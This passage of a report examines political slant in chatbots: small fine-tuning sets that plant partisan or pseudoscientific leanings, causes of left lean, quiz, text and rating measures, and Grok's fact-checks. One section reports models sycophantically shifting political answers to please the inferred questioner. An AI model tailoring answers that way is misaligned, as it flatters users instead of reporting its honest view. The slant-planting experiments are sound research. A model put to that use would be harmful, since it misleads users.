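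Rozado edited the training answers by hand. He based some on views common among Republican voters and others on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. He then had another OpenAI model rephrase them to enlarge the set. The resulting set had 5,282 pairs of prompts and answers, according to his post quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*. The computing for the whole project, including trial runs and tests, cost less than $300.

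*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) describes how Rozado later built a larger version and a left-wing counterpart from GPT-3.5. Both also learned from answers that GPT-3.5 had written for that purpose. Training the pair cost about $2,000, according to an essay quoted on the university course page *How Chatbots became Political*.

| Model | Main published sources | Snippets of text | Total length |
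|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | The Atlantic, The New Yorker, books by writers such as Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million tokens |
| RightWingGPT | National Review, The American Conservative, books by writers such as Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million tokens |

Rozado gave RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT 11 political quizzes. On all four quizzes that plot results on two axes, RightWingGPT moved into the right-leaning region and LeftWingGPT moved the opposite way. The other seven quizzes gave similar results. Rozado (2025) later combined quizzes with three other tests in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* and found that both models were closer to the extremes than any of 20 ordinary chatbots.

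Graham and colleagues showed that much less data can give a model a political slant, and that the data need not be openly political. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, defensible answers to economics questions, written from either a right-leaning or a left-leaning viewpoint. Another model scored the results from 0 to 1 for political lean. On subjects outside economics, such as criminal justice and the environment, the right-leaning version moved 0.19 to the right on average and the left-leaning one 0.17 to the left. Fifty answers about workplace policy that emphasised diversity had nearly the same effect as the left-leaning economics answers.

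These side effects could be large. A version trained on 100 answers that favoured country music scored 0.65 on a scale of hard-right extremity, compared with 0.09 for the original model. Graham and colleagues suspect that the model picks up a whole persona from the examples and applies it elsewhere. But the size of the effect depends on the model and the test. The economics answers shifted Google's smaller Gemma 3 by only 0.04 and 0.09, and GPT-4.1 itself moved only slightly on a separate opinion questionnaire.

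In their most worrying experiment for shared facts, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 100 pseudoscientific answers about food safety. The model became more credulous on every subject tested, including history and the weather, and its score for challenging dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.10. The score fell to 0.58 for a version trained on accurate answers in the style of a wellness magazine, so even the style of correct information can weaken a model's resistance to false claims. This matters for products like Enoch, whose makers have used alternative-health articles as training data.

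### Selecting the pretraining text

The most expensive approach is to change the model's training data. An operator could remove documents that lean one way, add more that lean the other way, or do both, and then train a new model. Users would see no instruction or list of sources that revealed the slant. In principle, this approach has the broadest effect, because the model would learn its facts as well as its tone from the selected text.

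Ordinary data cleaning does not have this effect. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the English text used to train three open models, excluding code and mathematics. The developers had filtered their data differently, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in all four pretraining collections, and the balance of opinion on eight policy issues was very similar across them.

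A developer who wanted to balance the text would have to select documents by their political lean. In the largest collection, 3.8% of the sampled documents leaned left and 2.2% leaned right, so deleting the surplus would remove fewer than 2% of all documents, but testing the result would require pretraining a model again. The deletion might not work, because the sorting program sometimes mistook left-leaning documents for neutral ones, and later training could bring the lean back. Ceron and colleagues measured existing collections and did not retrain a model on altered ones.

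### Why an added outlook is often shallow

Most branded chatbots start from a general model trained on trillions of tokens of public text. Rozado's right-wing training set had only 6.8 million tokens. A set that small can teach a model which answer to pick on a political quiz, but it cannot replace everything the model has learned about history, medicine or economics.

RightWingGPT's writing sounded less partisan than its quiz results alone would suggest. Although the model scored as strongly conservative overall, it used only slightly more of the phrases typical of Republicans in Congress than of those typical of Democrats. Rozado suggests this may be because Republican phrases such as "balanced budget" are rarer in everyday English.

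Gab's Arya has a similar weakness. It answered almost every question in the Brookings quizzes as a conservative, but gave differing answers to 42.5% of them when the testers repeated the question, which suggests that it has no settled outlook. It also garbled some of the answer options, writing "agreeStrongly" instead of "Strongly agree", for example.

Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it is "not actually easy" to make a model spread one person's ideology quickly. The experiments with 200 economics answers are consistent with his claim, because they show that a slant spreads easily but not that its author can control where it goes. Someone who wants a chatbot to be conservative about taxes may also get one that repeats race science, and it may still keep the original model's views on another subject. To give a chatbot a consistent outlook,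 a developer would need examples and tests for each subject, which would cost far more than the first few hundred dollars of training.

### How mainstream models come to lean left

A chatbot can develop a political slant without anyone ordering it. Researchers have offered four main explanations for the left lean of mainstream models: the training text, the people who rate answers, safety rules, and the facts themselves. All four can operate together.

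Musk favours the first explanation, blaming "woke" content on the internet. Ceron and colleagues found some evidence that the training text matters. They compared opinions in that text with the models' answers on the eight policy issues, and the two matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). Most of the models already leaned the same way before fine-tuning. But eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation cannot show that changing the text would change the answers.

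Research on social stereotypes fits this account. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that models acquire stereotypes very early in pretraining, along with basic language ability, and that later stages change them only a little. Partisan bias may not follow the same pattern, though.

Other evidence suggests that the slant comes from the later stages of training. In Rozado's 2024 tests, five models that had only been pretrained scored near the political centre. He called this result inconclusive because such models often reply incoherently, and 42% of their responses were unusable. When he added other methods in 2025, pretrained models leaned mildly left, and finished chatbots leaned further left. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen an existing lean, or it may just make the model coherent enough for a test to detect one.

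Raters could contribute to a chatbot's slant without meaning to. Developers often use raters' choices to train a reward model, a program that scores new answers. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, gave three openly available reward models 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Rozado points out that raters may choose what they think their employer expects, so their own politics need not be the reason.

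Companies also tell raters what to look for. xAI instructed its "AI tutors" to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to a Business Insider investigation described by CBS News. Fine-tuning examples can be lopsided too. Only about 2.5% of the fine-tuning and preference data that Ceron and colleagues examined was political, but left-leaning items outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one in one set and four to one in the other.

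The clearest sign that later training can add a preference comes from international politics. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven families of open models before and after this training. For six of the seven developers, the training moved answers towards the developer's own country or region, often from a more neutral starting point. Favouring a country or region is different from leaning left or right, but the result suggests that text from the web is not the only source of a model's slant.

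Safety rules are another plausible cause of political slant, though the evidence is less direct. A rule against demeaning minorities could lead a model to reject some conservative arguments about immigration or gender more often than liberal ones. Google's AI-generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis showed that trying to prevent one bias can create another. Researchers cannot easily isolate the effect of the rules because the standard preference datasets mix judgements about harm with judgements about helpfulness and truth.

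Fulay and colleagues came closest to separating these goals. They trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using scientific questions, facts from Wikipedia and similar material, after removing the few political items. These models had no safety training and were not trained on raters' preferences, yet they scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Safety rules and raters' tastes therefore can't fully explain the left-leaning slant, at least in these small models.

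One possible explanation is that the facts favour the left on some subjects. Climate change is the most likely example, and the models did prefer left-leaning statements about energy. But they also preferred left-leaning statements about labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values, and right-leaning statements about taxation and the death penalty. The models may instead have learned in pretraining to associate one side's language with reliable sources. Wording may also have affected the results, because GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements.

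The cause of the lean matters to anyone who wants to remove it. If a model's answers favour unions because its raters did, a developer can correct this without making any answer less accurate. But if its answers attribute global warming to humans because the evidence supports that conclusion, pushing them to the right would introduce errors.

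## How political slant is measured and perceived

Researchers mainly test a chatbot's politics by giving it a fixed questionnaire, scoring the text of its free answers, or asking ordinary people which way its answers lean. The first two methods measure slant, and the third records how people perceive it. All three tend to place mainstream chatbots on the American left, but estimates of how strongly they lean vary by method. Among the well-known chatbots, Grok has ranked as the most left-leaning in some tests and the most conservative in others.

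### One question in three tests

The Political Compass Test, an online quiz that researchers often use on chatbots, includes the statement "The death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes." A chatbot has to strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, score these answers as 2, 1, −1 and −2, and reverse the sign when agreement is the left-wing answer, as with a statement against criminalising marijuana. Agreeing with the death penalty statement is the right-wing answer, so a chatbot that disagrees gets −1. Its overall score is the average across the statements, and a negative score means it leans left.

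In a free-text test, the researcher asks a chatbot whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty and lets it answer in its own words. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes an answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The answer favoured abolition, arguing that execution allows no second chance and that human life always has value, but left out victims' families and deterrence. A judge sorting answers by their arguments would label this one left-only. Adding a sentence about deterrence could change the label to "both sides", even if the recommendation stayed the same.

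In a rating test, people read two models' answers side by side without knowing which model wrote which. They say whether one is more biased, both are, or neither is, and in which direction. Raters saw an Alibaba model's answer as left-leaning. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who helped run the test, reports that they rated an answer from Google's Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted.

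The quiz records a verdict, the text score records which arguments appear, and the rating records an impression, so one chatbot can get three different results without any of the tests being wrong.

### Questionnaires

In late 2025, Brookings tested seven chatbots with the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and the 16 questions of Pew's Political Typology Quiz, which sorts people into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The testers asked each question three times, each time in a new chat, and kept the most common answer. They told the chatbot to choose the option it thought most appropriate. If it refused, they again told it to pick one of the listed options, up to five times.

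Grok was the only mainstream chatbot whose lean had changed noticeably since earlier tests. It had moved to the right on the Political Compass, yet its answers to Pew's quiz placed it in the "establishment liberal" group. Truth Search's answers placed it in Pew's "outsider left" group. Arya was the most conservative on both quizzes. Asked in Pew's quiz to rate each party from 0 to 100, nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined, but Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

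The repeated demands make some of these scores hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly chose an option and always added context about the debate. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often. When it did choose, it sometimes wrote that the choice was arbitrary and that it was answering only because the testers insisted. The quiz counts such a choice like any other. The demands also differ from ordinary use, since few users would ask about the death penalty and then insist five times on a one-word reply.

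The form of the question can reverse the result. An early study asked ChatGPT itself how Democrats and Republicans would answer, and reported that the model had a liberal bias. According to a critique, *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Colin Fraser found that ChatGPT's "opinions" agreed with Republicans most of the time when the average Republican came before the average Democrat in the prompt.

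A score also depends on whom the researchers compare the model with. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with 60,000 American voters who answered a 2022 election survey. The researchers told each model to pretend to be a US voter, gave it the survey's questions, and placed models and people on a single scale computed from the main pattern in their answers. Strong Republicans averaged about +4.2 and strong Democrats −3. Every model fell on the Democratic side. The models had looked more moderate when compared with legislators and judges.

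### How the questioner's politics change the score

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether a model's score also depends on who seems to be asking. In April 2026 they gave six models the Political Compass Test, 25 items from Pew's typology and 1,540 questions from Pew's regular surveys. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. When the prompt contained only the question, all six leaned left on all three instruments.

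The researchers then added one sentence before each of the 500 survey questions that divide Americans most by party and before each item on the two quizzes. One version read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another named a progressive Democrat instead. The items and answer options stayed the same. The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses.

For the survey questions, they calculated whether each model's answer was closer to those of the Democrats or the Republicans Pew polled between 2017 and 2021. The distance depends on how many steps along the list of options separate the model's answer from the respondents' answers. If most Democrats strongly opposed the death penalty and most Republicans strongly favoured it, a model that somewhat opposed it would count as closer to Democrats. The table gives the range across the six models.

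| Questioner's stated identity | Share of the 500 questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the figure for no identity |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Naming a conservative Republican lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On the Political Compass, DeepSeek-R1 went from −1.26 to +0.73, and only GPT-4o stayed left of centre. The models moved about eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat.

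Törnberg and Schimmel attribute much of this to sycophancy. A bare multiple-choice question gives the model a clue about who is asking, and the model may adjust its answer to suit that person. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the descriptions named a researcher, a pollster or someone similar. When asked which option the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time if the questioner's identity was not stated, 87% if the questioner was the progressive Democrat, and 19% if the questioner was the conservative Republican. If the models already answer a bare question as though a liberal academic had asked it, telling them that the questioner is progressive would change their answers little. An audit would then measure the model's guess about the auditor along with any lean the model has.

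Other results limit this explanation. On a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, the models placed the unnamed questioner at 3.9, almost exactly in the middle. Three more identities without a party label (an ordinary American, a student with civics homework and a retiree) shifted the answers by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. The left lean therefore remains when the questioner seems to be an ordinary citizen.

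Part of the imbalance may also be arithmetical, because a model that already gives the Democratic answer to three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. A model might treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer in that role. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes but doubt it explains everything, since the models named a preferred answer even when the prompt gave no identity.

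The test ran through an API without a system prompt, so the consumer apps may respond differently. The models as tested did lean left when the questioner revealed nothing about themselves. But a score from that condition alone would badly mispredict the answers a self-described conservative gets.

### Scoring free-text answers

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the replies by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The table shows the share of replies in each category, as reported in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

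| Chatbot | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude (Opus 4.8) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini (3.1 Pro) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

These shares are not equally certain. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the same 93% for Gemini, and a later replication gives the same figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude. But The Decoder also reports that Grok and Arya skewed left more often than not, which does not quite fit left-only shares of 40% and 50%. The order at the two ends is secure, and Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, likewise describes ChatGPT as the most often left-leaning and Gemini as offering both sides.

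Grok gave both sides in only about a quarter of its replies, but Mediaite counts it among the most balanced chatbots. Grok's left-only and right-only answers nearly cancelled out in the total. Someone who asked Grok a single question would probably have got a one-sided answer, while Gemini almost always gave both sides.

The replication, a LessWrong forum post called *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, argues that the Post's instructions produced much of the effect. The newspaper had told the chatbots to write at a ninth-grade reading level, not to give "the essay" a title, and to use no more than 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. The author ran the test again on two of the models, removing the restrictions step by step.

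| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | About 80% | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without questions about fringe positions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step removed questions on which few Republicans supported the supposedly right-wing answer, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule is reasonable for studying live disputes between the parties. For GPT-5.5, however, the left-only share had already fallen by more than half before this step, so the instructions mattered more than the choice of questions.

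A model could mention arguments from both sides every time and still choose the left-wing policy every time, as a reader's comment on the post observes. The author therefore rescored the remaining answers by stricter criteria. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments substantial treatment. For Claude, 29.5% showed a preference for the left, and all of those still treated the right's arguments seriously. By this measure, the lean is real but smaller than the Post claimed.

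Two AI models did the scoring in the replication. They can evidently handle a simple label, since one matched the Post's own labels in 178 of 180 cases, but judging slant is harder. Hall reports that AI models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of Americans. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. An AI judge with the same tendency could rate an answer as left-leaning when most readers would call it balanced.

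The Post's 180 labels also imply about 30 questions per chatbot, so one answer changes a chatbot's share by more than three percentage points. Claude and Grok differ by a single answer, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large for one answer to matter.

### Ratings by ordinary Americans

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked the public to judge the slant of chatbot answers in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) confirms that the answers were anonymous, so a company's reputation could not directly influence the ratings.

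Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left lean in nearly all the models' responses. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. This agreement across parties is strong evidence that the perception is more than a partisan grievance. If people simply saw bias in any answer that differed from their own opinions, Democrats should have seen many of the same answers as leaning right.

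The size of the perceived slant varied considerably between models. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives average scores for two of them, where zero is neutral and negative numbers mean a slant towards Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and people saw it as leaning left on 27 topics and neutral on three. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and people saw it as leaning left on six topics, right on three and neutral on 21. When the researchers grouped the models by company, Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. OpenAI's had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's.

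Both Democrats and Republicans saw the models from Musk's xAI as more left-leaning than those of any company except OpenAI. Hall and his colleagues later repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, and Grok was rated the most left-leaning. In that round, Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five main models.

The researchers also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The models then expressed more ambivalence and used words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides" more often. People saw less slant in these answers, and Polarization Research Lab reports that the effect was strongest among Republicans. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models in future. They stated this interest just after reading an answer, so it is only weak evidence of which chatbot they would later use. Still, the result suggests that a mainstream developer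 could address part of the conservative complaint by changing a few lines of instructions.

Hall goes further and takes the ratings as a sign that people do not want an echo chamber. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality scores to answers they judged unslanted than to answers that leaned towards their own side. But the causation could run the other way, because people who like an answer may be more willing to call it unslanted. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to decide in advance which answers take a side.

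### Neutrality as balanced approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality by how people on opposite sides of an issue respond to an answer. A neutral answer is one that both sides approve of about equally and as much as possible. The study produced a dataset called PARETO.

Let *s₁* be the average approval of an answer among people on one side of an issue, and *s₂* the average among people on the other, each between 0 and 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |*s₁* − *s₂*|. Stray and colleagues call this point maximum equal approval.

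Suppose three answers about the death penalty get these scores from its supporters and opponents:

- Answer A gets 0.70 from supporters and 0.50 from opponents.
- Answer B gets 0.65 from supporters and 0.64 from opponents.
- Answer C gets 0.50 from both.

C has no gap, but both sides like B better, so C is not on the frontier. A and B are both on it, and B is the neutral answer because its gap is smaller than A's. The rule prevents a chatbot from counting as neutral by refusing to answer or by displeasing both sides equally.

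The study grouped people by their position on each issue rather than by party. This mattered for the death penalty because participants' opinions on it had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative overall, so party would have been a poor guide to their positions.

Stray and colleagues chose 20 disputed issues and took ten prompts on each from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to heated ones. Five models gave their default answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from both. The 7,434 participants each rated four answers on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", without knowing which model had written them. The resulting 208,152 evaluations come from only 29,736 readings of an answer. The table gives average approval across all the issues, and its last column shows how often an answer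 was on the frontier among the eight versions tested.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side | Issues on which it was on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
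| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |

Every model except Grok leaned liberal by this measure. Yet conservatives liked Grok's answers no better than GPT's and slightly less than Claude's. The gap between liberal and conservative approval was small for Grok because liberals liked its answers less. Grok's answers appealed more to liberals on abortion and a universal basic income, and more to conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

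GPT's balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, more often than any other version. Answers written for a reader's own side scored about 0.75, and the balanced version lowered approval by less than 10% on average. This does not quite match Hall's finding that people prefer unslanted answers to ones that favour them, but it suggests that partisan chatbots have modest appeal on most subjects. Abortion was the clearest exception, where balance lowered approval among conservatives by 26%. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

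People also approved less of answers to heated prompts than to neutral ones. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* similarly reports more bias with emotionally charged prompts. Neutrally worded quizzes may therefore miss the conversations in which chatbots do worst.

### Why Grok's place keeps changing

Studies published between May 2025 and mid-2026 put Grok in very different places.

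| Study | Grok models tested | Measure | Grok's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood and colleagues | xAI models available by early 2025 | Slant that raters saw | Second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* | Several, by 2025 | Survey answers compared with voters' | On the Democratic side, but the most conservative on average |
| Hall | Released by late summer 2025 | Slant that raters saw | Most left-leaning |
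| Brookings | Late 2025 | Two quizzes | Further right than before on one, liberal on the other |
| Stray and colleagues | Grok 4.1 | Gap in approval between opposing sides | Almost no lean |
| The Washington Post, according to Mediaite | June 2026 | Arguments in the answer | Slightly more left-only than right-only |

Part of the explanation is that the product kept changing. By July 2025, updates had moved most of Grok's answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to New York Times figures quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A rating from that spring may be a poor guide to Grok 4.1, the version that Stray and colleagues tested.

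Version changes cannot fully explain the conflicting results, though. The voter comparison and the first results from Westwood and colleagues both appeared in May 2025, yet Grok ranked near opposite ends in the two. In the voter comparison, models answered a survey as if they were voters, while Westwood and colleagues asked people to judge what the models wrote. A model could choose fairly conservative survey answers and still write paragraphs that readers find liberal.

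The questions also differed. Westwood and colleagues asked directly about policies, including tariffs and whether Russia is an ally. Stray and colleagues used Reddit posts, most of which already favoured one side. Their issues included deportation and taxes on the wealthy, on which Grok leaned conservative.

Finally, perceived slant differs from unequal approval. Liberal and conservative raters can agree that an answer leans left yet approve of it equally, perhaps because the liberals find it blunt or badly argued. Neither research team tested the other's version of Grok with its own method, so nobody can say how much of the disagreement each difference explains.

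### What a slant score can mean

A slant score is most useful for comparison. If two chatbots answer the same questions under the same conditions, a large difference between their scores probably reflects a real difference in their answers. The same test can also track one chatbot over time, as Brookings did with Grok. But a score has little meaning outside its test. ChatGPT's 30-word replies to the Post's questions were one-sided 80% of the time, but that figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

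Measuring slant also requires choosing a centre. The makers of the Political Compass quiz chose one, and the average American voter is another. Stray and colleagues point out that earlier studies seldom argue that either is neutral. Their own standard depends on public opinion, so the same answer could become neutral or stop being neutral as opinion changes. Party positions change too. The LessWrong post gives the examples of tariffs and birthright citizenship, on which many Republicans have abandoned positions they once shared with Democrats, so a model that kept giving the same answers would appear to drift left.

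A single average score can also hide opposite leans on different subjects, as Grok's did in the PARETO study. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed commercial models were much more progressive on cultural questions than openly available ones, and they conclude that one left–right scale is not enough. A chatbot's average across 20 issues is of little use to someone who cares mainly about abortion.

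Perceived slant is also limited as a predictor of which chatbots people choose, because the raters in these studies did not know which company's chatbot had written an answer, while real users do. Iyengar and Hahn's experiment with news logos showed that a brand alone can attract or repel readers. Conservatives may therefore trust Grok more, and liberals less, than blind ratings of its answers suggest.

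A slant score does not measure accuracy. Hall recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm, and Gemini replied that it was up to each person to decide. That answer would score well on a test that rewards balance.

Both large rating studies deliberately focused on values. Stray and colleagues asked about carbon taxes, for example, rather than whether the climate is changing. They expect readers' objections to misleading arguments to push balanced answers towards accuracy, but have not tested this. Westwood and colleagues chose topics that facts alone cannot settle, and Hall suspects that some people may see a chatbot that simply states facts as biased. Two chatbots could therefore get very different scores in these studies while agreeing on every checkable fact, or get the same score while contradicting each other about what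 happened.

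## Whether rival chatbots disagree about facts

Finding out whether rival chatbots give people different facts requires comparing their answers on checkable claims; slant scores are not enough. Most of the evidence compares Grok with mainstream chatbots. On checkable claims, Grok and the others contradict each other less often than their reputations suggest, and some of the contradictions probably have nothing to do with politics. They differ much more when researchers force them to recommend a candidate.

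### Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity on X

X users can ask either Grok or a Perplexity bot for fact-checks. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed all 1,671,841 such requests made in English between February and September 2025. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. Real users asked these questions and read the answers, whereas most audits put invented questions to an API.

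When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one bot called the post true and the other false. In the remaining third, they partly disagreed, presumably because one gave a firm verdict and the other a qualified one.

Professional fact-checkers also disagree, so agreement on barely half the posts may not be as poor as it sounds. The researchers had human fact-checkers rate a sample of 100 posts and compared their ratings with the bots'.

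| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity, on posts that both rated | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

The human fact-checkers disagreed with one another on more than a third of the posts, so much of the disagreement between the bots probably reflects how hard the posts were to judge. Both bots still agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through the API did better, and did not fall significantly short of that level of agreement. Something about how Grok ran on X may therefore have made it less accurate than the underlying model.

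*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites figures from what appears to be a later version of the study, which used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. On those numbers, Grok 3 was about as reliable as another professional, though the professionals often disagreed among themselves.

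Wack and Warren also compared the two systems, using requests from January and February 2026. They took a sample of Grok's verdicts and asked Perplexity's search model whether the main claim in each post was accurate. Where the model reached a verdict, it matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These figures can't be compared directly with the older study's 52.6%, because they leave out Grok's mixed verdicts, which make up much of the disagreement in a count that includes them. The rates of direct contradiction are closer, at about 18% of Grok's firm verdicts in the newer study and 13.6% of all jointly rated posts in the older one.

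Neither rate shows how many of the contradictions are political, because Grok also contradicts itself and so will sometimes contradict its rival by chance. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found that Grok's verifications were often inaccurate and conflicted with one another. To separate chance from politics, researchers would have to ask each bot about the same post several times and see how often its verdict changed. The posts that both bots rated are also an unusual group. Some users may have tagged the second bot because they disliked the first one's answer, which would overrepresent disputed claims in the sample.

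Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate posts inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts, the same pattern that earlier research had found among professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people. This result counts against the idea that Grok gives conservatives a separate set of facts. If Grok favored its owner's political allies, it should have rated their posts accurate more often. It could still be more lenient toward them than Perplexity, though not by enough to reverse the pattern.

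Grok and Perplexity differed more in who used them than in how they answered. Users who requested fact-checks from Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Both groups were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans.

The name of the bot also affected how people responded to its fact-checks. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading a chatbot's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. But responses split along party lines when participants knew the fact-check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. Democrats and Republicans can therefore disagree about whether to believe the same accurate fact-check, which weakens shared facts even if every chatbot gives the same answer.

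Readers often have little besides a chatbot's name to help them judge its answers. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

Many of the posts that people question have no other public check. Of the 29,294 questioned posts in Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% displayed a Community Note, a correction beneath the post that X users write and rate together. X does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate, whereas Grok rated as true 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a firm verdict. According to the news site Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found in a working paper that people wrote, rated and requested fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than the earlier trend predicted. If chatbots are replacing the notes, X is replacing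 corrections produced jointly by users of different politics with verdicts from a bot that one party trusts less.

### Polarising statements and ordinary errors

Posts on X are often ambiguous, so clear claims that divide the parties might be a fairer test of ideology. Rayner compared Grok-4 with its rivals on ten polarising statements and found that its answers were much the same as theirs. Ten statements are too few to establish how often the models disagree, but Grok-4 did not stand out even on the sort of question where a chatbot built to give conservatives different facts should differ from its rivals.

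Mainstream chatbots can disagree about plain facts even when no ideology is involved. Working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven AI services before the 2026 midterms. These included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, but no ideologically branded product. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report on the study, says that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline.

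Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude's errors included registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Even so, two neighbours using different mainstream chatbots could easily have received different deadlines without either company wanting that. A factual difference between Grok and ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence of political design unless it exceeds the differences among mainstream products.

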